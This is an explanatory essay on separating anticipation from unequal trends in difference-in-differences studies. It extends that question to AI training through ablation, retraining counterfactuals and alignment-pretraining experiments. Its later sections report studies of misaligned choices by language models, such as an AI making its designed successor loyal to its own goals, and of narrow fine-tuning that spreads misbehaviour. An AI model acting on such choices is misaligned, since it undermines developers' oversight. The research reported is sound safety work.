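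People who could not have known about a change, or could not have gained by acting early, should not change their behavior before it happens. Alpert's comparison of chronic and acute drugs uses this idea. Acute illnesses are mostly short and unpredictable, so patients can hardly postpone treatment until coverage begins. Use of chronic drugs fell before Part D started and use of acute drugs did not, which counts against any explanation that would have reduced both, such as a general fall in patients' incomes. A safety warning or price increase confined to chronic drugs could still explain the difference. The prediction can also fail when anticipation is real, because the informed group may affect the uninformed one. If some firms raise wages ahead of a rule, their competitors may have to follow even if they have not heard of the rule.

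The last prediction is that if the expected event is called off, a reaction to it should reverse, while an unrelated trend should continue. Asset prices provide the clearest cases because investors can reverse a trade at once. Elsewhere, a reversal may have other causes. A recession can both stop a planned rule and bring the outcome back down. A temporary dip also recovers by itself, so the recovery in rejected job-training applicants' earnings did not establish what had caused Ashenfelter's dip. The absence of a reversal is weak evidence too, because some reactions are hard to undo. A doctor who has moved a practice to another state, for example, will probably stay there if the legislature drops the cap.

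Each pattern has other possible explanations, but these mostly differ from one pattern to the next, so a case that fits several predictions is much harder to dismiss than one that fits only the first. Even then, the evidence may show only that people anticipated the change. Malani and Reif note that without a record of what people expected, researchers can show that expectations matter but cannot work out the treatment's full effect.

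### Who should bear the burden of proof

Demanding proof of anticipation also introduces a bias. Fitzgerald calls it an "appeal to ignorance" when researchers infer that an effect is absent because nobody has produced significant evidence for it. He is criticising the misuse of insignificant estimates, but setting φ to zero until someone proves otherwise has the same form. When there is little evidence about early reactions, often because nobody asked people what they expected, researchers who follow this rule treat a null for the measured change as a null for the total. Roth and colleagues describe "no anticipation" as an "often hidden assumption" of the standard method, so the sceptic's default is also a substantive claim about behaviour.

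Malani and Reif also compare the consequences of two possible mistakes. If people anticipated a policy and the researcher ignores the anticipation, the estimate will usually be biased. If nobody anticipated it and the researcher allows for anticipation anyway, the estimate becomes less precise but stays unbiased. A sceptic would answer that this holds only if the policy was not a response to the outcome, which those who accept the conventional diagnosis dispute. If the policy was such a response, allowing for anticipation can add bias too.

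The better default depends on the case. Malani and Reif consider anticipation a reasonable explanation when people look ahead, have information about the coming treatment and gain by acting before it arrives. The sceptic has a strong case when one of these conditions clearly fails, as it did for Danish workers in 2021, who had no chatbot to prepare for. When a government publishes a costly rule two years before it takes effect, all three may well hold, and assuming that φ is zero then needs as much justification as assuming that it is 8.

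## The view that only a range can be reported

When the data cannot separate anticipation from unequal trends, both positions described so far rely on an assumption about φ, the effect already in the baseline. Those who credit all the earlier movement to anticipation set φ equal to the pre-trend, while the sceptic sets it to zero. Some economists would rather state how large φ and δ (the gap in underlying trends) could plausibly be, and report every total effect consistent with those limits. For example, if the measured change θ is 0, and a researcher allows φ to lie between 0 and 3 and δ between −1 and 1, the total effect θ + φ − δ lies between −1 and 4.

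The range is only as good as the limits, so most of the work goes into justifying them.

### Limits on unequal trends

Earlier data can supply a limit on δ. Rambachan and Roth (2022), in *A More Credible Approach to Parallel Trends*, build on a study of American gun laws by Manski and Pepper. They assume that the two groups diverge after the treatment by at most M times as much as they did before it, comparing one period with the next:

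|δ in any later period| ≤ M × (largest |δ| in any earlier period)

Setting M = 0 assumes parallel trends. Setting M = 1 allows the departure from parallel trends in each later period to be as large as the largest earlier one, which Rambachan and Roth consider a natural benchmark when there are about as many periods before the treatment as after it. Researchers can also raise M until their conclusion fails, which happens at the breakdown value.

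France cut value-added tax on sit-down restaurants from 19.6% to 5.5% in July 2009, and an earlier study found that restaurants' profits rose relative to those of other service firms. With M = 1, Rambachan and Roth's confidence interval for the 2009 effect runs from 0.07 to 0.31 on a log scale, or an increase of roughly 7% to 36%. The breakdown value is about 2, but France was in recession in 2009, and restaurants may have diverged from other firms more than in any earlier year. The conclusion also weakens over a longer period, because that divergence can grow every year. For the average effect over four years, the interval at M = 1 includes zero.

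These intervals allow for sampling error in both the pre-trend and the later change. Roth and colleagues point out that the intervals tend to widen when the pre-trend is uncertain. The same uncertainty makes an ordinary pre-trend test easier to pass.

A limit based on the worst earlier period suits sudden shocks. For slow changes, such as long-run shifts in who works, Rambachan and Roth instead limit how much the slope of the trend gap can change from one period to the next. They apply this to state laws that made school districts bargain with teachers' unions. The ordinary estimate is that the laws reduced the later employment of women who had been at school under them. But women's employment in those states was already declining, and the estimate is less negative than a straight-line continuation of that decline, so adjusting for the decline makes the estimated effect positive. If the slope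 may change by about 0.01 per period, the data no longer rule out zero effect. Rambachan and Roth calculate that a change in teacher quality of one-fortieth of a standard deviation per period would be enough to change the slope that much.

The choice between the two kinds of limit can therefore change the conclusion. In an example in *Trading Scope for Credibility in Difference-in-Differences* (2026), the first kind made an estimated effect of 6.7 look robust, while the second gave a range too wide to be useful. Separating groups by when they started treatment and dropping those with steep pre-trends brought the estimate close to zero. That estimate covers only the remaining groups, and the treatment may have had a larger effect on the others. *Beyond Pretrends* (2026) instead lets researchers choose how much weight to give each earlier period. When the earlier data closely follow a particular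 trend, *Beyond Parallel Trends in Staggered Difference-in-Differences* (2026) recommends a single estimate based on that trend; otherwise, it recommends bounds.

Researchers already use such limits in work on AI. *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem* (2026) estimates how AI search affected activity on the discussion site Reddit. The breakdown value is 0.30 for comments per day and 0.50 for the number of people commenting, so a later divergence half as large as the worst earlier one would undo either finding. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (2026), a related study of Google's AI summaries and visits to Wikipedia, states that the earlier gaps measure differences in trends only if nobody anticipated the treatment. All these calculations depend on that condition.

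### Adding anticipation

Fenaroli drops that condition. If anticipation began only in the last period before the treatment, the pre-trend Δ is δ₀ + φ, and the earlier gap in trends is δ₀ = Δ − φ. Applying Rambachan and Roth's rule to this gap limits the later one to M × |Δ − φ|. For any given φ, the total effect therefore lies between

θ + φ − M × |Δ − φ| and θ + φ + M × |Δ − φ|

The more of the pre-trend anticipation explains, the less reason there is to expect the trends to differ later.

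Suppose a study measures a change of 0 and a pre-trend of 6, and let M = 1. If none of the earlier movement was anticipation, the treated group was already gaining 6 on the comparison group. Without the treatment, it might have gained another 6, which would make the treatment effect −6, or the trend might have reversed, which would make the effect +6. If all of the earlier movement was anticipation, there is no evidence of unequal trends and the total effect is exactly 6.

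| Anticipation allowed | Total effect when M = 1 | M at which the effect may no longer be positive |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 6 | −6 to 6 | 0 |
| 2 to 6 | −2 to 6 | 0.5 |
| 3 to 6 | 0 to 6 | 1 |
| 4 to 6 | 2 to 6 | 2 |
| 5 to 6 | 4 to 6 | 5 |
| exactly 6 | 6 | none |

So with M = 1, the effect is surely positive only if more than half of the earlier movement was anticipation. More generally, let a be the least anticipation allowed. The lower end of the range is then a − M(6 − a), which is positive when M is less than a/(6 − a). The last column gives this limit for each row. Plotted against a, the limit forms a curve called a breakdown frontier. Fenaroli takes this idea from Masten and Poirier's *Inference on Breakdown Frontiers* (2017). The effect is surely positive when M is below the curve, and otherwise the evidence is inconclusive.

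Relaxing a second assumption can narrow the range. In the example, the range is 12 wide with no anticipation and 4 wide with anticipation of at least 4. Fenaroli proves that, with a single pre-trend, this can happen only if the researcher assumes that there was some anticipation. Merely allowing for anticipation, as in the first row, never narrows the range.

The example also assumes that anticipation is between 0 and 6, so that neither anticipation nor the underlying trend worked against the earlier movement. If anticipation could be anywhere from −2 to 8, the range would be −10 to 10. If the pre-trend were flat and the measured change were 0, anticipation of up to 4 could have offset an opposite trend, and the total effect could be anywhere from 0 to 8. As in the French case, the range widens with time. If the measured change is still 0 one period later and anticipation is at least 4, the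 range is 0 to 8 instead of 2 to 6.

### Calibrating with an announcement

Requiring "at least 4 of the 6" needs some justification. When a policy has a clear announcement date, Fenaroli tries to justify the requirement using that date. Nobody can have anticipated the policy before it was announced, so any gaps between the groups' changes in that period show how unequal the underlying trends were. If the trends were no more unequal between the announcement and the policy's start, any gap beyond that amount must be due to anticipation.

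Suppose the largest gap before the announcement was 2 and the gap after it was 6. The underlying trends then account for between −2 and 2 of the 6, which leaves 4 to 8 for anticipation. With M = 1 and a measured change of 0, the total effect is between 2 and 10. A sceptic can still object that an unusually large shock after the announcement would produce the same numbers, and the method would count most of it as anticipation.

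Medicare Part D suits this method because the law passed largely unexpectedly in December 2003 and coverage began in January 2006. Fenaroli used data from 2000 to 2007 to compare prescription drug spending by people aged 65 to 70 with that of people aged 60 to 64, and tested the conclusion that the coverage raised spending in 2006. Without anticipation, the breakdown value is about 1.97.

The calibration indicates that anticipation lowered spending by between 0.27 and 0.50 times the largest pre-trend in each of the two years after the announcement. This agrees with Alpert's finding that people put off buying drugs. Allowing for this anticipation lowers the breakdown value to between about 1 and 1.6. The conclusion therefore still holds if trends were no more unequal after the start than before it, though only just when the breakdown value is about 1. These breakdown values are central estimates,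 and the lower limits that allow for sampling error are smaller. Another weakness is that the calculation assumes equal anticipation in both years, although Fenaroli expects most of it close to the start, since few patients can go without needed medicine for long.

Fenaroli's other application is closer to a null result because it tests the conclusion that an effect was small. In the 2007–2008 school year, New York City began giving some public schools more money under its Fair Student Funding reform. Better-funded public schools could draw pupils away from nearby private schools and force some to close. On average, a public school had about 3.4 private schools within a mile. Fenaroli asked whether the data rule out a loss of more than 0.1 of a school, or about 3%.

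The litigation behind the reform ran from 1999 to 2006, which left no clean period before the news. Fenaroli therefore limited anticipation to a share k of the total effect. Putting φ = k × ATT into the identity and solving for the total effect gives

ATT = (θ − δ) / (1 − k)

If 30% of the effect came early, the full effect is the measured change, corrected for unequal trends, divided by 0.7. Without anticipation, the conclusion that the loss was small holds for M up to about 1.3. If anticipation may account for as much as 30% of the total, that conclusion fails at an M of about 0.52. Values above 1 are realistic, because the financial crisis overlapped with the period after the reform and may have hit neighbourhoods differently. A reader who allows for both anticipation and uneven effects of the crisis can't rule out the larger loss.

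### Limits on who anticipates

Gong (2021), in *Bounds for Treatment Effects in the Presence of Anticipatory Behavior*, keeps the parallel trends assumption and limits only anticipation. The paper assumes that at most a share π < 1 of the treated group anticipates the treatment, and that their early reaction is, on average, no larger than the effect of the treatment itself. Gong defends the second assumption by arguing that people have little reason to react more strongly to a guess about the future than to the actual event.

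If the early reaction goes in the same direction as the effect, the total lies between θ and θ/(1 − π). If it goes in the opposite direction, the total lies between θ/(1 + π) and θ. With π = 0.5, an estimate of 6 becomes a range of 6 to 12 in the first case and 4 to 6 in the second.

Gong applied the method to a programme in Illinois in the early 1990s that paid experienced teachers to retire early. An earlier study had found that the programme did not harm pupils' test scores and may have raised some of them. But teachers who expected to leave soon may have made less effort beforehand, which would have lowered the baseline. Gong took the proportion of experienced teachers as the upper limit on how many anticipated the programme, and concluded that the reported effect could be too high by up to about 30%. The gain in reading scores across all grades, reported as 0.009, becomes a range of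 0.006 to 0.009. The gain in eighth-grade reading stays statistically significant until the limit is raised to roughly 70% to 75% of the treated teachers.

This approach is much less useful for a null result. Gong's range is a multiple of the measured change, and any multiple of zero is zero. The two limits together rule out from the start the possibility that early reactions add up to the whole effect. Fenaroli's New York formula has the same property when trends are parallel and k is less than 1. Either approach can show that a small measured change is part of a larger total effect, but a researcher who suspects that firms had fully complied before a rule began needs limits on φ that don't depend on the measured change.

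Gong relaxes one of Fenaroli's conditions by allowing for people in the comparison group who wrongly expect to be treated. The usual estimate then need not be at either end of the range, because early reactions in the comparison group can push it the other way.

### When a wide range is enough

A range from −6 to 6 can be enough to decide whether a rule is justified, though critics complain that it decides nothing. It depends on how large an effect someone needs. If the rule is worthwhile only when it achieves an improvement of at least 8, this range is enough to reject it, whatever caused the earlier movement. If an improvement of 1 would justify the rule, −6 to 6 is not enough to decide, but 2 to 6 is. If the threshold is 4, neither range is enough, because both include values above and below it.

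Masten and Poirier avoid the complaint by starting with a conclusion and finding the weakest assumptions that would support it. They report these assumptions as a frontier, and readers can judge whether they are believable. In their example, on how having been a child soldier in Uganda affected wages, sufficiently modest conclusions held even when both main assumptions failed to some degree, but some stronger conclusions held only when no more than one failed.

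A narrow range isn't necessarily better. If the groups happened to move together before the treatment, Rambachan and Roth's rule allows hardly any divergence afterwards, even if a recession has begun since. M = 1 is a convention, and the French and New York cases both give reasons to use a larger value.

When the threshold falls inside the range, narrowing the range requires a different kind of evidence, about either what people knew or what the outcome would have been without the treatment.

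## The view that the baseline must be rebuilt by experiment

Researchers who study how people react to news have to argue about φ and δ because they cannot run the same country twice. But if some earlier ingredient of a model's training may already have taught what a later stage is meant to teach, the developer can train the model again without that ingredient and then apply the later stage. This produces the missing counterfactual as a model that researchers can test.

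Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets Credit or Blame?*, define the effect of a training stage in this way. Let Y(1) be the finished model's score on some test. Let Y(0) be the score of a model that went through the same training steps but skipped those of the stage in question. The effect of the stage is

τ = Y(1) − Y(0)

This is the economists' definition of an effect, except that here researchers can observe both terms.

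### Ablation

Ablation is the removal of part of a system to see what changes. The word comes from biology, where it means removing part of an organism. Allen Newell, one of the founders of AI, used it in a 1974 tutorial on speech recognition. Engineers had designed every component of the speech recognition systems, but they could not tell how much each one contributed to overall performance. Ablation works only if the system can still run without the part, even if less well. Many early AI programs stopped working when a part was removed, so researchers sometimes put in a crude substitute, such as an exhaustive search in place of a clever one.

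With neural networks, "ablation" can mean two different experiments. Researchers can switch off part of a finished model while it runs, which takes little compute, to see what the model relies on. They can also leave something out of training and train again to see what the model would have become without it. The results can differ because a network trained without one part may learn to do the same job with another.

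### Why removing a working part can change nothing

Suppose two parts of a network do the same job and either is enough. Removing one of them changes nothing, so a researcher who tests them one at a time will conclude that neither matters.

The rest of the network can also compensate for the loss. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a toy network whose output is y = x + f. The first part produces x, which normally equals the input u, and a later part produces f. If the later part is a backup, f is 0 while x equals u and becomes u when x is removed, so the output is u either way. If the later part instead cancels the first, f is always −x and the output is always 0. In both networks, removing x has no effect on the output.

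McGrath and colleagues removed layers from a language model with 7 billion parameters as it completed 1,209 factual statements. Compensation was strongest when they removed middle layers, with later layers restoring about 70% of the lost signal. They warn against treating a weak ablation result as a sign that a component is unimportant. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) reports similar compensation across model sizes and families, though it is usually incomplete.

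*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) traces the compensation to particular components of GPT-2 small, an old model that researchers have mapped in detail. In the test, Mary and John go to a store, John gives someone a drink, and the model has to supply the name "Mary". Three attention heads, components that move information between words, help produce the right name. The intact model scores that name 2.57 above the wrong one. Removing all three heads changes this margin by only 0.28, or about 11%, because eight other heads make up for the loss. Removing both groups at once does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

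Gong and colleagues look for such backups by measuring the effect of removing each candidate head, both with the three main heads in place and without them. Removing a backup has a larger effect when the main heads are gone. Ranking heads by this increase separated the eight known backups from the rest with a score of 0.941, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The best method that examined only the intact network scored 0.665. When they instead removed other sets of three heads, causing similar damage, the score fell to about 0.40, so the backups respond to the loss of these particular heads rather than to damage in general. Gong and colleagues also prove that a fully dormant backup can look exactly like an irrelevant component when researchers measure each component only in the intact network.

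Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, dispute the idea that such components are dormant. They reduced a component's signal in steps instead of simply deleting it, in four models that judged whether statements were true. At a dose of λ = 1 the signal is intact, at 0 it no longer distinguishes true from false, and at −1 it is reversed. A backup that switches on in an emergency should do nothing until the signal falls below some level. Instead, 68 of 81 downstream components responded roughly in a straight line:

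E(λ) = own + γλ

Here E is the component's support for the correct answer, "own" is the part that does not depend on the main signal, and γ is the slope. In 52 of the 68 components, γ was negative, so these components counteract the main signal even in the intact model. With invented values of own = 1 and γ = −3, such a component contributes −2 when the signal is intact and +1 when it is gone. The same line gives both values, although the change looks like a backup switching on.

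Ahmad and colleagues found that seven of the ten heads they could test in GPT-2 small's naming task also followed a straight line, all seven with negative slopes. The straight line holds only within the signal's normal range. They chose the components in the four larger models by the words those components promote or suppress, so the share with negative slopes may not be typical. Whichever account of compensation is right, removing one component at a time can understate its importance, so researchers also need to remove suspected components together.

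### A two-by-two example

The effects of two parts of training can overlap in the same way. Suppose a developer can add safety data to the pretraining text, fine-tune the model for safety, do both, or do neither. The table gives invented misbehaviour rates for the four resulting models.

| | No safety fine-tuning | Safety fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| No safety data in pretraining | 40% | 10% |
| Safety data in pretraining | 12% | 9% |

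Fine-tuning alone lowers the rate by 30 points, from 40% to 10%. In a model that has already had the safety data, it lowers the rate by 3 points, from 12% to 9%. The safety data lower the rate by 28 points alone and by 1 point when added after fine-tuning. Together the two lower it by 31 points, although their separate effects add up to 58, so 27 points are overlap.

A study that fine-tunes only the model with safety data covers only the bottom row. With 500 test prompts per model, the difference between 12% and 9% has a standard error of about 1.9 points, so the study would report a null result. With the same number of prompts, the 30-point effect in the top row would be more than eleven standard errors from zero.

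Part of the overlap is arithmetic, since no fine-tune can remove 30 points from a rate of 12%. Comparing ratios avoids this problem. Fine-tuning alone removes three-quarters of the misbehaviour, and if it did the same after the safety data, the rate would fall from 12% to 3%. It falls only to 9%, so the effects of the safety data and fine-tuning overlap even when measured as ratios.

The Shapley value gives each ingredient a single figure. The game theorist Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a way to divide the gains from cooperation. It averages what an ingredient adds over every order in which the ingredients could be added. With two ingredients there are two orders:

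- Fine-tuning: (30 + 3) / 2 = 16.5
- Safety data: (28 + 1) / 2 = 14.5

These shares add up to the full 31 points.

The three figures for fine-tuning have different uses. For a developer whose model has had no safety data, the relevant figure is 30, the number of points by which fine-tuning would change the rate. For one who already uses the data and is thinking of dropping the fine-tune, it is 3. The 16.5 divides credit for the joint result without regard to order, but no choice open to the developer changes the rate by 16.5 points. Some people would also object that order should count, because pretraining always comes first. Assigning credit in order of training gives 28 points to the data and 3 to fine-tuning.

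The Shapley value also requires a model for every combination of ingredients. Five ingredients need 32 models and ten need 1,024.

Many studies fill only part of the table. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) compares a model trained on safety reflections only in post-training with one trained on them in both pretraining and post-training, and reports that the first recognised 80% of unsafe responses and the second 91%. This comparison measures what pretraining reflections add when the model also gets them in post-training, but it cannot show what the post-training reflections add, because that would require a model trained without them.

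*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a complete table. Post-training lowered the rate of misaligned choices from 45% to 34% in the ordinary model, and left it at 9% in a model also trained on synthetic documents about well-behaved AI. But the post-trained models were also prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of post-training.

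### Ways to rebuild the baseline

The most direct design is to train every model from scratch. Tice and colleagues did this with models of 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on about 550 billion tokens, or word fragments. Each run took about 20,000 hours of computing on Nvidia's H100 chips. The design assumes that the runs differ only in the text suspected of causing the effect, which is hard to arrange because removing text leaves less training data. For one model, they filtered out discussion of AI, which removed 9.3% of the pretraining data, and repeated other documents to make up the difference. That model therefore differs from the ordinary one in how much text is repeated as well as in content. A filter can also miss some of its target text, which leaves part of the effect in the baseline.

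*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) avoids the gap by keeping harmful documents in the filtered model's training batches but giving the model no training signal for predicting them. Every batch therefore matches the corresponding batch in the unfiltered run.

A developer can save compute by branching from an intermediate checkpoint, a saved copy of the unfinished model. Zhang and colleagues' definition requires only the checkpoint from just before the stage, from which the developer resumes training with that stage skipped. Some of Tice and colleagues' models share their first 500 billion training tokens and differ only in the last 50 billion, about 9% of the total.

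Branching works only if the suspected ingredient entered after the checkpoint. Anything the model learned earlier is in both branches, so the comparison cannot reveal its effect. The result also applies only to that point in training, and an ingredient may work differently if it is added earlier. Tice and colleagues found that adding their documents late captured most of the benefit, while Minder and colleagues found that some benefits appeared only when their safety reflections were included throughout pretraining.

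Zhang and colleagues also offer a way to estimate a stage's effect without retraining. They take the change each training step made to the model's parameters, approximate how it carried through the later steps, and add up the results. Adding them up is a weakness when ingredients overlap. In the invented example, the method might correctly find that removing the data would lower the score by 1 point and removing the fine-tune would lower it by 3. It would then predict a drop of 4 points from removing both, when the true drop is 31.

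Researchers can also edit the training data so that the baseline cannot already contain the effect. In *DATE-LM* (2025), training Llama 3.1 8B on true facts did not improve its factual accuracy. When the training data included false versions of facts, the model gave the false answers much more often, so the training procedure worked. The null result for true facts was probably a case of absorption, because the model had probably learned most of them in pretraining. In models with about 1 billion parameters, which had probably learned fewer of the facts, both kinds of training had an effect.

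Training on edited facts usually takes no more than another fine-tune, but it assumes that a model learns edited and original content in the same way. False facts contradict what the model has learned, so they may be easier or harder to teach. The design also shows only that the training can change the model. Measuring what the true facts would have added if pretraining had not included them still requires a model that has never seen them.

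Another way to get such a model is to train it only on text from before a certain date. A model with a cutoff before November 2022 should have learned nothing from ChatGPT's answers. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) surveys several families of such models. TiMaGPT has twelve small models with cutoffs from 2011 to 2022, ChronoGPT has yearly versions from 1999 to 2024, and TypewriterLM has 7.24 billion parameters and learned from 54 billion tokens of English written before 1913.

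The training cutoff has to be reliable, and often it isn't. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes a 13-billion-parameter model with a 1930 cutoff that could correctly name the US president in 1936. Another model, trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875, produced the phrase "Digitized by Google". Even a perfect cutoff removes too much, because the model also misses everything else that people wrote after that date. A difference between a 2021 model and a 2024 model could come from chatbot transcripts or from three more years of computer code. Each cutoff also requires a new pretraining run, and early cutoffs leave much less text to train on.

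The last design adds a control to an ordinary fine-tuning study. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) studies how training on a narrow set of bad answers can make a model misbehave on unrelated questions. For twelve of the thirteen datasets, the researchers also trained a second copy of each model with the same prompts and settings but good answers. These control models showed almost no increase in misbehaviour, so the increase in the others came from the bad answers rather than from fine-tuning itself.

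A matched control requires one more fine-tune. It relies on two assumptions, that the harmless version differs only in the suspected content and that it has no relevant effect of its own. The second assumption can fail. Domingues and colleagues cite evidence that even harmless fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training. The control also doesn't reveal absorption, in which the original model already behaved as the fine-tune was meant to make it behave, so both copies would show no change.

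### Seeds and scale

Two models trained by the same recipe also differ, because training starts from random values and takes the data in random order, both set by a number called the seed. Domingues and colleagues gave each pair of fine-tunes the same seed, which makes the comparison fairer but cannot show whether another seed would give the same difference. Tice and colleagues lacked the resources to repeat their training runs, so their error bars reflect variation across eight versions of the test prompts, not across runs. They do cite evidence that training is fairly stable across seeds.

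If the misbehaviour rate has a standard deviation of 2 points across seeds, the difference between two single runs has a standard error of 2 × √2, or about 2.8 points, which is nearly as large as the 3-point effect in the invented example. Detecting a 3-point effect with 80% power would take about seven runs of each kind. At 20,000 H100 hours per run, the fourteen runs would use 280,000 H100 hours.

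Averaging over seeds also changes which effect is measured. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (Lesci, Meister and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes an effect averaged over many training runs from the effect in one particular model. A developer choosing a training recipe needs the average, but an investigator studying why a released model misbehaves needs the effect in that model, which may differ.

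Cost pushes researchers toward small models, whose results may not hold for larger ones. Minder and colleagues trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens and 3-billion-parameter models on 500 billion. At each scale, they compared models trained with safety reflections throughout pretraining to models trained without any. On a test of risky choices in moral dilemmas, the reflections gave an advantage of about 2 points at the smaller scale and 18 at the larger. A researcher who ran only the smaller experiment could have reported a null result for an intervention that made a large difference in the bigger model. The study used one seed at each scale, so chance may account for part of the increase, and even the larger model is tiny compared with commercial systems.

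### Which assumptions the experiments replace

Lesci and colleagues apply difference-in-differences to training to measure how much a model memorises a passage. They define memorisation as the effect that training on the passage has on the model's ability to predict it. The treated group is a batch of passages that the model sees at a given step, the comparison group is a set that it never sees, and the baseline is the step before.

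An economist has to assume parallel trends, but a developer who assigns passages to training at random makes them hold on average. The no-anticipation assumption, taken literally, also always holds here, but it does not rule out absorption, where the model has already been trained on a near-copy of a passage. In that case, the estimate correctly shows that training on the passage itself added little.

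The five designs differ in which of the two assumptions they replace.

| Design | What it assumes | Cost | How it can fail | Assumption it replaces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full retraining | Runs differ only in the suspected ingredient | Full training for each model | Replacement data add differences; too few seeds; small models mislead | No anticipation and parallel trends |
| Branching from a checkpoint | The ingredient entered after the checkpoint | Later stages only | Earlier learning is in both branches | Parallel trends |
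| Editing the data | The model learns edited and original content alike | Usually one fine-tune | Shows that training can work, not what the original data added | No anticipation |
| Text from before a date | No later text has leaked in | Full training, often on less text | Leaks; everything else written later is missing too | No anticipation |
| Matched harmless fine-tuning | The control lacks only the suspected content | One more fine-tune | The control has effects of its own; the original model already has the behaviour | Parallel trends |

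Full retraining without an ingredient makes that ingredient's φ zero in the earlier identity and reduces δ to differences between seeds, provided that nothing else changed. Branching from a checkpoint is like moving the reference period back, and choosing the checkpoint is like choosing k. An earlier checkpoint leaves less of the effect in the baseline but requires more retraining. Going further back weakens the parallel trends assumption for an economist but not for a developer, who can give both branches the same data from the checkpoint onward.

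McGrath and colleagues note that causal analysis of a neural network is almost the opposite of most causal analysis in the real world. Researchers know the network's entire causal structure, can intervene as often as they like and can read every variable at once. None of this is true of an economy. To retrain or branch, economists would have to return Denmark to October 2022 and let it develop without ChatGPT. Editing the data would mean changing what everyone had read about AI, and the equivalent of a dated model would be a working economy in which no one had heard any news since 2021. A government could introduce a harmless rule as a control, but firms would still know that the real rule was coming.

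Economists can still run experiments within an economy, such as the one with business owners in Kenya, but the treatment and control groups both face wages, prices and competitors' plans that may already reflect what people expect from AI.

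## Whether safety fine-tuning adds what the base model lacks

When safety fine-tuning hardly changes a model's test scores, either the training is weak or the model had already learned the behaviour in pretraining. A developer who believes the training is weak will look for better fine-tuning data, while one who believes the model had already learned the behaviour may work on the pretraining text instead, or decide that a lighter fine-tune is enough.

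### Refusals before safety training

*Base LLMs refuse too* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024) found that models already refuse many harmful requests before fine-tuning, at a time when it was still common to assume that they learn to refuse only during it. The paper tested three base models (Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B) and a chat version of each on 100 harmful instructions, and counted an answer as a refusal if it began with a stock phrase such as "I cannot". On average, the base models refused 48% of the harmful requests, more than half the chat versions' rate of 90%. Both refused about 3% of harmless requests.

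Base models may have learned to refuse from ChatGPT output in their training data. Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2 came out after ChatGPT, when the web already contained many of its refusals. But LLaMA 1 was trained on web text collected before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and it also refused about half of the harmful requests, so copied ChatGPT answers can't explain every refusal that appears before safety fine-tuning.

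LLaMA 1, however, seemed to refuse differently from Qwen and Gemma. In those two models, the base and chat versions appeared to use the same internal signal, and Kissane and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning had strengthened an existing mechanism. LLaMA 1's signals matched those of its chat version, Vicuna, less well. The base model gave short, blunt refusals where Vicuna gave long, moralising ones, and strengthening the base model's own signal often produced replies that it didn't understand the request. Fine-tuning may therefore have built something new, even though the base model's refusal rate was already substantial. But LLaMA 1 is also less capable than the other two and sometimes just repeated the instruction, which could explain the difference.

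The study doesn't establish where the early refusals came from, because the developers of Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2 disclosed little about their pretraining data. Readers of *Base LLMs refuse too* pointed out that Google had filtered unsafe content from Gemma 2's training text, and that the training text for Qwen2, the successor to Qwen 1.5, included instruction data and material written by earlier Qwen models. Such a "base model" may have had some of its post-training during pretraining. In the same discussion, a test of Pythia 12B, whose training data is public, gave a refusal rate of only 13%. The rate rose to 100% when the prompt first described a helpful and polite assistant, although many of those refusals were again claims of being unable to comply. Kissane and colleagues warn against relying on the exact rates.

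### Changing what a model reads about AI

Finding the source requires changing the pretraining text, as Tice and colleagues did with discussion of AI. Their test gives a model a scenario and two possible actions, one of them misaligned. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to the model's own. Tice and colleagues trained the ordinary model and the one without AI discussion, described earlier, and two more with synthetic documents added to the pretraining text. These documents made up about 1% of the text and showed AI systems behaving badly for one model and well for the other. All four models then had the same post-training, on about two million example conversations and 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers.

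The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices on the 2,671 questions that the synthetic documents covered. The prompts told the base models that they were an artificial intelligence, so the closest comparison after post-training is with the results under the "AI assistant" prompt.

| Pretraining text | Base model | Post-trained, "AI assistant" prompt | Post-trained, no system prompt | Post-trained, "helpful, honest, and harmless" prompt |
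|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 44.7 | 41.0 | 34.9 | 33.5 |
| AI discussion removed | 30.9 | 31.4 | 30.8 | 27.7 |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 50.8 | 26.8 | 26.9 | 20.9 |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9.2 | 12.4 | 13.2 | 9.3 |

The documents about aligned AI lowered misalignment by 35.5 points before any fine-tuning, and 28.6 points of that difference remained after post-training with the closest prompt. Pretraining can supply this behaviour.

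The first and last rows form a two-by-two test of whether the aligned documents also make post-training unnecessary. Post-training did not improve the model with the aligned documents, which looks like absorption. But it also did little for the ordinary model, which went from 44.7% to 41.0%, only about 1.4 standard errors. That model had plenty of room to improve, so the training was weak on this test. Tice and colleagues suggest this is because the safety examples mostly concerned misuse, such as toxic content and dangerous requests, while the questions concern deception and power-seeking.

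The same post-training reduced misalignment by 24 points in the model pretrained on documents about badly behaved AI. Tice and colleagues think that early exposure to a bad behaviour may make it easier to train away later. When they added those documents only near the end of pretraining, the post-trained models still chose the misaligned action about 47% of the time, more often than the ordinary model. The effect of fine-tuning can therefore depend heavily on earlier training, so a null result in one model is poor evidence that the method is weak in general.

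Changing the system prompt also moved the rate by up to 7.5 points among the post-trained versions of the ordinary model, twice the change from post-training itself under the closest prompt.

The aligned documents also closely resembled the test, with about 2,800 written for each question. On another 1,503 questions without matching documents, the aligned documents still lowered the base model's rate from 39.6% to 5.9%, so the model hadn't just memorised answers. But a model can also reach a low rate without the added documents. The released model Olmo 3 7B chose the misaligned action 13.6% of the time under the "AI assistant" prompt, close to the 12.4% in the table. Its pretraining and post-training both differ from those of Tice and colleagues' models, so we can't tell from this comparison which stage produced the low rate.

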